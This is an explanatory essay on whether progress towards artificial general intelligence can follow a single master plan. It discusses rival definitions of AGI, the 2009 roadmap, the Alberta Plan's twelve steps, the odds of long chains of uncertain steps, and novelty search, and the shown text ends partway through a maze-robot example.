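# Can AI progress be reduced to a single master plan? Roadmaps to AGI and their limits

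## What a master plan for AGI would have to contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Since the 1950s, scientists, companies and governments have drawn up plans for reaching it step by step. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), human-level AGI has gone in about a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

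A master plan, in the strict sense, is a single plan, fixed in advance, that names the goal, the steps and their order, and that everyone working on the problem has to follow. AI as a field has never worked under such a plan, but many narrower plans share its assumptions.

Engineers plan a bridge by working backwards from the finished structure. The traffic determines how strong the deck must be, the weight of the deck determines the piers, and the piers determine the foundations. They then build from the foundations up. Ground surveys turn out wrong and costs overrun, but engineers can work out what each step requires of the one before it because the strength of steel and concrete is known. Policy planners call working backwards like this backcasting. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, a group starts with a preferred future and asks what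 had to happen just before it, and what before that. Working backwards from AGI fails at the first step because nobody yet knows which methods would be sufficient to build it, so the last step in an AGI plan is a conjecture about research, as are most of the steps before it.

### What counts as AGI

The companies that are trying to build AGI define it differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares their definitions: OpenAI's founding charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google describes AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes a point at which AI can match people at all tasks. None of the three specifies which human is the standard. It could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average of humanity, and Fletcher and Khan point out that the route to AGI may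 depend on which standard is chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use, ranging from the ability to do most paid work to a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people to score ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. These models have since been superseded, but the method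 still gives planners a goal that other people can check.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects every standard of this type. It argues that people vary too much, and that there is no canonical list of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed resource budget for comparing a machine with a person. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison with no precise theoretical content. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect avoid the problem by choosing the adult, the tasks and the weights themselves. Those choices are good enough for a plan, provided everyone working on it accepts them.

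People do not yet agree on what counts as AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the "AGI era" had begun. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reported objections. The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The foundation behind a reasoning test declined to call Astra AGI, although the model had done very well on the test. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman himself describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

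Others think the date passed long ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large chatbot-style models, which were barely articulate but general. He separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early promoter of the term AGI, disagrees, saying that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. A plan for reaching AGI is therefore already complete, complete as of September 2026, or still unfinished, depending on whom one asks.

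### The methods in current plans

Most current plans start from the language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and reason. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

Much of the further training is reinforcement learning. A program attempts a task, such as playing a game or writing code, and receives a score for the result. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

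Scaling means improving AI by using more computation, more data and larger models with broadly the same method. Algorithmic progress means improving the method so that the same performance takes less computation. The two are easy to confuse because they happen together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make a given amount of computation go about 3 times as far. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to roughly tenfold yearly growth in "effective" computation. They attribute the algorithmic part mostly to the accumulation of many small improvements. Since a company can't order these improvements years ahead, as it can hardware, even a plan to do "more of the same" depends on some research that hasn't happened yet.

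### The parts of a plan

Industry has long used a looser kind of document, the roadmap, which is a published sequence of research steps or milestones leading to a stated goal. Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, traces the technique to the electronics company Motorola in the 1970s, whose first published roadmap covered the next ten years of car radios. The semiconductor industry produced the first roadmap for a whole sector in 1992. For any roadmap, Phaal asks what the destination is, where the starting point is, how to get from one to the other, why to act and by when. A project plan covers what people will do and when. According to *Roadmaps (technology Planning)*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, a roadmap also explains why particular investments are necessary.

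A master plan has to be stricter than either. It would need:

- A defined goal, precise enough for two people who distrust each other to agree on whether a given system has reached it.
- A list of steps, each of which is work that somebody could actually begin.
- An order, with reasons for it. If one step uses the result of another, it has to come later. GO-Science has planners draw these dependencies as arrows, and getting them right is the main difficulty in its roadmapping workshops.
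- Milestones. A milestone is an observable result that people take as a sign that a step is complete.
- Dates, or at least durations.
- An allocation of effort, meaning how much money, computation and staff each step gets.
- Someone with the authority to hold people to all this, by moving a budget or stopping a project. Without that person the document is advice.

Britain's 2022 plan for self-driving vehicles, which GO-Science uses as its example, has many of these parts. It runs to 2025 along three tracks (safety, legislation and commercial use), with dated entries such as changes to the Highway Code in July 2022 and an approval scheme in place by 2025. Much of it was also within the planners' control, because a government can schedule a consultation or a bill. In GO-Science's backcasting exercise, the group sorts critical events by whether they are wholly, partly or not at all within its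 control. In an AGI plan, the data centres and hiring would be wholly or partly within the planners' control, but the discoveries would not be within it at all.

Professional roadmappers seem wary of rigid plans even in fields easier than AGI. One lesson Phaal reports from a Dutch government study of 78 roadmapping initiatives is that the work is exploratory and the plan should stay flexible enough to include what people learn along the way. Motorola required a "minority report" with each consensus roadmap to keep dissent on record.

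Several other kinds of document resemble a master plan but do a different job. A research agenda sets out questions worth pursuing without claiming that the answers add up to a finished system. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) is closer to an agenda than to a plan, despite its title. Its three broad priorities are integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction and self-aware learning, but it goes into detail mainly about resources: national research centres funded for a decade, each with around 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students. AGI was not its stated aim, and one could carry out every recommendation without getting any closer to AGI.

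A forecast is an estimate of what will happen and when. It contains no tasks, so someone can expect AGI by 2035 and have no idea how to build it. Forecasters commonly extend past trends, and GO-Science warns that such models become less reliable over longer periods because they assume a fixed view of how the system works. A scenario describes one possible future, which planners use to test their decisions whether or not they think it likely. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts more like scenarios, the way defence planners prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability.

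### One route, a knowable route, a concentrated effort

Arguments for a master plan tend not to separate three claims: that one route leads to AGI, that people can know the route in advance, and that they should concentrate their effort on it. Each claim can be true while the other two are false.

A master plan for AGI would have to claim that only one route leads there, that the route can be known in advance, and that effort should be concentrated on it. Each claim can hold without the other two. A combination lock opens to only one sequence, but someone who has lost the combination cannot work it out beforehand and would be foolish to stake everything on a single guess. Commuters into a large city know a road that will get them to work, but there are several others, and the road would jam if everyone took it. Concentration can make sense even if several methods would each lead to AGI and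 nobody can say which. Suppose each method needs an experiment so expensive that the whole budget pays for just one. Splitting the money would fund several experiments too small to work, so it would be better to pick one method, even blindly.

In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice reject the first claim, arguing that there are probably many paths. They recall that the organisers of a 2009 workshop on an AGI roadmap had hoped for a road but came away with something more like a mountain, with many ways up and no way to tell from the bottom which was easiest. This also counts against the second claim, but it leaves the third open, since researchers who can't compare the routes may still do best to work together on one.

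Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute that enlarging a single model is the only path to AGI. They give a theoretical argument that systems of several cooperating components can learn from far fewer examples. If they are right, there is a second path, perhaps a better one, but enlarging a single model may still lead to AGI. They also point out that no single model leads on every benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a system could do most intellectual work well without being the best at any of it.

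*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out twenty-three constraints on general intelligence, argues that none reduces to another, and concludes that no single new architecture or advance in computing will produce AGI. On this view, any path to AGI would have to include embodiment, causal reasoning, cultural transmission and more. This is compatible with a master plan, which could start from the twenty-three constraints as a draft list of requirements. If the list is right, the argument counts only against plans that rely on one method.

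Hindsight makes the second claim look better supported than it is. Once something works, a historian can trace the steps that led to it, and those steps look like a route that was there all along, even if the success was lucky. Fletcher and Khan reconstruct how today's commercial systems came to dominate and find a series of choices, several of them more about business than science: to scale up one family of models, to sell access through managed interfaces, to package the result as an assistant, and to ally with the big cloud companies. They conclude that people made these choices without seeing their full consequences, though the outcome now looks inevitable. Their history shows that the existence of a route is little evidence that anyone could have drawn it beforehand, though it cannot show that the neglected alternatives would have worked, since hardly anyone tried them at the same scale.

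Better evidence would be a dated plan, written before the result and compared with rival plans from the same period. The comparison matters because if a hundred researchers each back a different plausible route and one works, one of them will have a plan that described it correctly, even if all hundred were guessing.

Proposed plans fall into five kinds: assembling a mind from parts, developing a system in stages roughly as a child develops, running a national programme, scaling, and building an AI to do the remaining research.

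### What depends on the plan

According to Musser, the pursuit of AGI has directed trillions of dollars in investment. It also shapes researchers' careers. Fletcher and Khan tracked leading researchers and found them moving among a small number of laboratories with a common intellectual background, which in their view narrows the range of designs that anyone tries. If the laboratories' shared plan has a flaw, few people with the skill to notice it are working on anything else.

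Safety work also depends on the plan, because the people who prepare safeguards have to guess what sort of system is coming and how long they have. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. They warn that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may appear before AGI on any definition, so precautions timed to the plan's last milestone could come too late. They would rather tie policy reviews to observable events along the way, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

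## Defining the goal and putting the steps in order

In October 2009 a group of AI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap to AGI. A roadmap normally runs from a known starting point to an agreed result, but the group began with neither, according to Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Researchers who worked on neural networks or robots wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who worked on logic wanted to start with language and inference. Gruetzemacher and Paradice add that each participant argued for the roadmap that suited their own design. According to a participant's account, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the more basic problem was that nobody knew which parts of intelligence were essential, or whether intelligence came from a few powerful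 principles or many unrelated tricks.

The group gave up on a single route and drew a landscape instead, with milestones that researchers could reach in different ways. Its main axis comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children pass through four stages:

- From birth to about 2, infants learn to perceive and move. They begin to search for hidden objects and to use simple tools.
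- From 2 to 6, children can represent things in their minds, through memory, drawing and language, but cannot yet fit these representations together logically.
- From 6 to adolescence, they master numbers and categories.
- From adolescence, they can reason deductively and think about hypothetical events.

The other axis, from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, tracks how far a learner draws on other people and on cultural tools such as books and calculators. The group placed seven milestones on this map, including learning unfamiliar video games, coping with a preschool, working through a primary school's reading curriculum and attending a high-school class. Another, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. The goal in the far corner, from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, is a system that could do most of the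 jobs people are paid for.

Adams and colleagues' map runs from infancy to adulthood, but they decided against requiring machines to acquire abilities in a fixed order because that would have favoured some approaches over others. They also let researchers skip the early stages. In the high-school scenario, for example, the system receives a ready-made symbolic description of the classroom, and hidden human staff can do the seeing and hearing for it if necessary.

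### AI did not develop in a child's order

By 2019, AI had made impressive advances in video games and school-level reading. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that these covered more than half of the 2009 roadmap, but thought it debatable how much of this was real progress towards AGI. Since then, AI has gone far beyond the top of Piaget's scale in mathematics while still making mistakes near the bottom of the scale.

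*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI's work in advanced mathematics with its mistakes on simple questions. It cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, made with AI's help, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It then tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of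 all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason reduced these much less than it reduced mistakes on text.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and reviewers kept only those where a failure would look absurd. Most people can do these tasks, but that is a lower bar than a person getting every version right every time. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent visual weaknesses in models, using 2,876 short questions on tasks from reading text in images to tracking objects, chosen because ordinary people solve them reliably.

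In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that playing chess was easier for computers than walking or recognising a cup, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that walking and seeing feel simple to people because evolution refined these abilities, which survival depended on, whereas chess feels hard because nothing in human ancestry required it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to build a machine that can do it.

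Child development shows the order in which one kind of organism, with a body, acquires its abilities, but not that the later ones require the earlier ones. Language models began with text, which already records much of what people have worked out, and reached research mathematics without first learning to handle objects as infants do. A planner who had insisted on reliable vision before starting on mathematics would have delayed the mathematics unnecessarily. Moravec's paradox is not a safe basis for a schedule either. Vision is a weak point, as the paradox suggests, but the best models now get nearly all of these vision questions right on any one try, though they lack consistency.

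### Whether AGI should be the goal

The 2009 group settled for a loose goal because it could not agree on an exact one. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AI research should not be aiming at AGI at all. They describe six "traps", each of which they think existed already and gets worse when people talk about AGI:

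- Illusion of consensus. People use the same word for different goals and assume that they agree, so they never argue about which goal is worth having.
- Supercharging bad science. Vague goals lead to vague hypotheses. If researchers don't specify what would count as "understanding", no result can refute the claim that a model understands, and they can present something they stumbled on as the confirmation of a theory.
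- Presuming value-neutrality. Any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Researchers who treat the definition as purely technical hide that judgement, sometimes from themselves.
- Goal lottery. Luck or money selects the goal, whatever its merits. One example is the chase for top scores on popular tests. Another is the decades in which the field neglected neural networks while industry went all in on expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied.
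- Generality debt. Developers promise that a system will be general, and so put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight different meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone.
- Normalized exclusion. Users, experts in other fields and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say in the goal. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed privately to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is not a definition that many outsiders would have chosen.

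The illusion of consensus and generality debt are the most damaging to a master plan, since two teams could finish every step and only then discover that they had been building different things. The goal lottery and exclusion look like hazards of any goal that attracts this much money, and dropping the word AGI might not do much about them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their case with examples but don't compare AI with a field that had similar funding and no such goal, so it is hard to know how much of the harm comes from the goal of AGI in particular.

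They recommend that a wider group of people choose many specific goals and pursue them by many routes. They concede that better definitions might rescue AGI as a goal, but they argue that people want it mostly because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to remove. If the field must have a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, an admirable aim but an even vaguer target for a plan than AGI.

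Hendrycks and colleagues attempt such a rescue with their ten-ability definition, and the breakdown of its scores is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 received zero points for storing new memories, four for visual processing, and the full ten each for mathematics and for reading and writing. Because the method adds the points up, a system with full marks on nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90% but still be unable to learn a job by doing it.

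*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal written at Google DeepMind, would give each AI system a profile instead of a single total. It also has ten headings, though different ones, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks as the AI, under the same conditions. The profile would show what share of those people the system outperforms in each area, so a serious weakness would stay visible. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet fill in a whole profile.

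A measure also needs someone to maintain it. An earlier Google DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by how well and how broadly they perform. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework has no set procedure for changing its levels or choice of tests, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. A company that can revise the definition of success can make its plan succeed by changing that definition.

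Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the target itself. They want a goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent because human intelligence is not general. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays badly by the standard of a modern chess program. They argue that misusing the word "general" matters even if such definitions can still guide the field, because the word describes the field's end goal and because a belief in human generality has led people to aim at imitating humans, which is too narrow. This is mainly a complaint about the name, since the same test could be called "human-level AI" without changing any of its tasks. Their own target is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also learn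 to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

How precise a goal has to be depends on its use. Adams and colleagues thought it practically impossible to measure general intelligence in fine detail, and adopted Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work as the best they could agree on. They argue persuasively that researchers with rival approaches can compare results if they work on the same tasks, even if they disagree about where the tasks lead. Putting steps in order requires a more precise goal. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills out of their definition, so a planner using it could drop the coffee-making robot, while one using Nilsson's goal would have to keep it because a great deal of paid work is manual. Even a perfect definition wouldn't settle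 the order. Burnell and colleagues chose to measure what a system can do and ignore how it does it, which is sensible for a test but doesn't show what to build first.

### The twelve steps of the Alberta Plan

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) propose twelve steps towards an AI that learns throughout its existence. They expected the work to take five to ten years.

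At every moment the system they have in mind receives an observation and a number, the reward, and then chooses an action. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. It has no separate training period, so whatever it does to learn or plan, it does all the time. The basic design has four parts. Perception summarises what has happened so far. Policies choose actions. Value functions estimate how much reward will follow. A model of the world predicts what each action would lead to, and the system plans by trying out actions in the model before it takes them. The twelve steps build these parts up from very simple versions:

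- Steps 1 and 2 are about representation, meaning which aspects of its input a system pays attention to. In step 1 it predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, while the right answer slowly drifts. After each example it corrects every weight: new weight = old weight + (step size × error × input). Engineers normally choose the step size by hand, and often use the same one throughout. The aim is an algorithm that learns a separate step size for each input, so that the system adjusts quickly to inputs that matter and slowly to the rest. In step 2 it invents new inputs, called features, by combining old ones. It can only keep track of so many, so it also has to learn which to discard.
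- Steps 3 and 4 take this into the stream of experience, where each moment depends on the last. In step 3 the system learns to predict the future course of many signals besides reward. In step 4 it learns to act, with an "actor" that makes choices and a "critic" that predicts how well they will turn out. The critic is the product of steps 1 to 3.
- Steps 5 and 6 adapt these methods to tasks that never end, where the sensible aim is a high average reward. Step 5 supplies the prediction methods and should need only small changes to what came before. Step 6 supplies test problems.
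- Steps 7 to 9 add planning. Step 7 develops planning methods that use the results of steps 1 to 3 and step 5. Step 8 puts everything so far into a first prototype, which can model only one action at a time. Step 9 is about which imagined situations the system should consider first, since it can't consider them all.
- Steps 10 and 11 give the system skills that take many actions. In step 10 it takes its most useful features and turns each into a task of its own. If one feature registers that a door is open, for instance, the task is to get doors open. The system learns a skill for the task, learns to predict what happens when it uses the skill, and then plans with it. The design in step 11, named Oak, keeps checking which features, tasks and skills have proved useful, and replaces the others.
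- In step 12 the finished agent helps a person or another AI to make better decisions.

Later steps depend on earlier ones. Step 10 makes skills out of the features that step 2 taught the system to find, so if those features are poor, the system will practise useless skills and plan with them. The steps are in this order so that researchers meet the hard problems early, each in the simplest setting where it arises. Sutton called this a "retreat" when he presented the plan, according to *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), an article from Amii, the Alberta institute where he works.

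Sutton and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading the list as a sequence. The word "roadmap", they write, suggests steps taken in order, which is partly right but overlooks "the uncertainties and opportunities of research". They expect people to depart from the order often and to start useful work at any step. Some of their own group had already made progress on whole systems, which come near the end of the list. They also argue that any plan for assembling a mind faces a dilemma, because a complete system can't be built before its parts exist, yet nobody can know which parts are needed until a complete system works. They propose working on the parts and the whole at the same time and accepting that some of the effort will be wasted.

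The plan is more modest than its twelve numbered steps suggest. The order of the steps isn't fixed, and the three researchers expect the later ones to change a lot as they approach them. The plan also doesn't restrict what members of the group do individually.

### LeCun's modules, and both programmes in 2026

In the same year LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It has six modules. One perceives, one predicts what will happen next (the world model), one scores how undesirable an outcome would be, one proposes actions, one holds short-term memory, and one adjusts the others to the task at hand. LeCun described the parts of the finished machine, whereas Sutton and colleagues mainly described the order in which to do the work. LeCun wanted the world model to learn mostly by watching, as an infant does, and to predict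 a simplified summary of the next scene rather than every pixel. The Alberta Plan instead requires the system to learn everything from its own observations, actions and rewards.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding to develop world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article describes preprints from May 2026, in which researchers close to LeCun supported the theory behind the training method but found that current models remain brittle. In November, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described one response, a world model that corrects itself while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected. LeCun co-authored the work. This is progress on one of the six modules, and it is unclear what would complete that module. According to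 蒋's Chinese-language overview of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that researchers don't know what such a model would have to represent.

The Alberta Plan's timetable ends sometime between 2027 and 2032, so in 2026 the plan is unfinished but still within its schedule. In a 2025 lecture, Sutton still presented Oak, the design in step 11, as a vision.

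Meanwhile, language models advanced by a route that both programmes had set aside. Sutton and colleagues gave low priority to special training sets and human assistance, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. After a year in which AI proved famous theorems, that judgement holds up only if the goal includes abilities that text may not teach, such as handling objects or learning continually. The goal might include these, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which is a failure at what the Alberta Plan puts first. Continual learning may still be a prerequisite for AGI, but it was not one for reasoning, since the builders of language models left it until late and got a long way without it.

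### What a chain of twelve steps is worth

Suppose that planners are 90% sure of each of twelve steps. If the plan works only when all twelve are right, the chance that the whole plan is right is 0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times:

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

So a plan whose every step looks solid has a 28% chance of being right as a whole. The 90% is only an illustration, and small changes to it change the result a lot. At 95% per step the plan has a 54% chance, and at 80% it has 7%. For a 50% chance overall, the planners would need to be about 94% sure of every step.

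The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that one step being right doesn't change the chance that the others are. In research this is rarely true, because the steps of a plan tend to share a premise. Suppose all twelve steps depend on the idea that an AI can learn everything it needs from reward, and this idea has a 92% chance of being true. If it is false, every step fails. If it is true, each step independently has a 97.8% chance of being right. Each step still has a 90% chance overall (0.92 × 0.978), but the chance for the whole plan rises to about 70% (0.92 × 0.978^12). If the steps were always either all right or all wrong, the plan would have the same 90% chance as any single step. Dependence can also lower the plan's chance below 28% if two steps compete, so that the conditions that favour one make the other harder.

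The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary and has no substitute. If three of the twelve steps turn out not to matter, the chance of completing the other nine is 0.9^9, or about 39%. A second way of doing a weak step would raise the odds further, which is one reason to fund several approaches at once. The Alberta Plan does not fit this assumption exactly. Step 6 mostly supplies test problems, which somebody else could supply, and the plan suggests that step 8 might turn out to be easy.

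The 28% is the chance that the plan, exactly as first written, needs no correction. It is not the chance of reaching AGI, because people who discover that step 4 is wrong will normally look for a replacement. The figure is a serious objection to a master plan fixed in advance, but Sutton and colleagues call theirs a working draft, so in their case it is mostly a forecast of how much revision lies ahead.

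People can abuse the calculation in both directions. A critic can make any project look hopeless by dividing it into more steps and giving each a 90% chance. Building a house takes hundreds of steps, yet builders regularly finish houses because they are far more than 90% sure of most steps and can redo the ones that go wrong. An enthusiast can leave out steps that nobody has thought of yet, which the calculation then treats as certain to succeed. A plan for something that nobody has built is probably missing some steps.

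### Two objections to building a mind from parts

Everything so far assumes that finishing a part brings the whole closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, thought researchers kept assuming this without evidence. He called it the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating any success in a limited task as the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to believing that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell revived the argument in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, which lists the fallacy as the first of four mistakes that lead researchers to expect too much too soon.

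In their 2009 roadmap, Adams and colleagues suggested that a system which did well on tasks covering half of the listed abilities would show very substantial progress towards AGI, and that one covering 90% would be almost there. That follows only if the remaining 10% is about as hard as the rest and the same design can be extended to it. They also quoted a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design which meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the others without losing what it has. The workshop left that problem to individual research groups.

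Dreyfus's argument shows that a first success doesn't prove there is a continuous path to the goal, but it doesn't show that no such path exists. Programs that predicted text looked like an excellent example of an early success that would lead no further, yet their successors now prove theorems. Someone who had dismissed them on Dreyfus's grounds would have been wrong about mathematics, though perhaps not about everything else that AGI requires. The fair way to use his objection is to ask, at each milestone, for some reason to think the method will extend to the next one. The Alberta Plan is vulnerable to this objection because it begins by solving problems completely in very simple settings. An algorithm that sets its own step sizes perfectly when it only adds up weighted inputs may be no use in a large neural network.

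The other objection is Sutton's own. In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. As computers got faster, general methods that could use the added computing power, above all search and learning, overtook the hand-built ones. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge researchers had worked hard to put in ended up holding their programs back. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in what people know about the contents of minds and include only methods that let a system discover such things itself.

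The plan cites his essay and tries to follow it, although its twelve steps and diagram of four components seem at first to conflict with it. The steps specify ways of learning features, predictions, skills and a model of the world, but none of them builds in knowledge about space, objects, people or language. What the system learns depends on its experience. The essay's objection applies much more strongly to a plan that would give a machine a separate hand-built part for each human ability, such as counting or reading faces. It doesn't apply to lists like the one by Burnell and colleagues, who use their ten headings to test a system, not to design it.

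Some tension remains, because the choice of components is human insight too. Sutton and colleagues drew their four components from a model that they regard as common to psychology, economics, neuroscience and control theory. They assume in advance that perception and planning are separate, and that long skills should grow out of single features. Vision researchers once had equally good reasons when they programmed their systems to look for edges, but learned systems with more computing power did better without that instruction. The four components could be surpassed in the same way if a large enough network learned to plan without a separate planning component. On Sutton's own account of the history, the researchers' confidence in their components and their early results would not be much evidence against this.

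## Choosing the next step by how close it seems to the goal

Researchers who can't work out the order of steps in advance could still choose one step at a time. They would pick a measure of closeness to AGI, try several changes, keep whichever raises the measure most, and repeat. They could use the ten-ability score by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a funder could back whatever work seems most likely to add the next few points. This plan is looser than a list of twelve steps because it fixes only the goal and the measure. It works if the discoveries that AGI depends on raise the score when researchers first make them.

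The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that a discovery usually doesn't resemble its stepping stones, the earlier discoveries it depends on. For example, engineers built the first electronic computers out of vacuum tubes, which others had developed for radio and telephones. Someone in 1910 who ranked inventions by their likeness to a computer would have put mechanical calculators at the top and radio parts near the bottom.

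If most stepping stones are like this, people who select by closeness will discard them and keep improving things that lead no further. A measure is deceptive when it improves along routes that end short of the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder the more its wearer pulls. Pulling is the obvious way to get free, but the wearer has to push both fingers further in first, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley add that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to identify its stepping stones in advance.

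In *Case Study 2*, a chapter of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) apply this to the quest for AI. In their view, researchers choose their direction by perceived progress towards human-level intelligence, and get papers published by meeting objectives for performance or theory. These incentives can deceive experts too, though they seem sensible. They see no reason to think that AI differs fundamentally from other kinds of innovation, and they suggest judging AI research by criteria that don't refer to an objective. Dreyfus had warned that an early success may lead nowhere, and Stanley and Lehman add that work which does lead somewhere may at first look like no progress.

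### Robots in a maze

Their main evidence comes from evolutionary algorithms. In these a computer creates a population of candidate programs, scores them, and copies the high scorers with small random changes. Normally the score measures closeness to a goal. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, it measures how much a candidate's behaviour differs from what the computer has already seen. For a robot in a maze, the procedure runs as follows:

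1. The computer creates a population of 250 small neural networks, each of which steers a simulated robot. The robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal.
2. Each robot gets a fixed time in the maze. The computer records where it stops and ignores how it got there.
3. The computer compares that stopping point with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones, and calculates how empty the surrounding area is. This is the robot's novelty score.
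4. If the score is above a set threshold, the stopping point goes into the archive for good.
5. The networks with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes that sometimes add neurons or connections.
6. The cycle repeats until a robot stops within five units of the goal. The goal plays no other part in the scoring.

The score in step 3, called sparseness, is the average distance to the k nearest recorded stopping points:

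ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's stopping point, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and "dist" in the maze is the straight-line distance squared. If k = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded corner, with neighbours 1, 1 and 2 units away, scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, with neighbours 10, 11 and 13 units away, scores (100 + 121 + 169)/3 = 130. At first a robot can earn a high score by crashing into a new stretch of wall. Once earlier robots have crashed into all the nearby walls, a robot can stop somewhere new only by steering around them.

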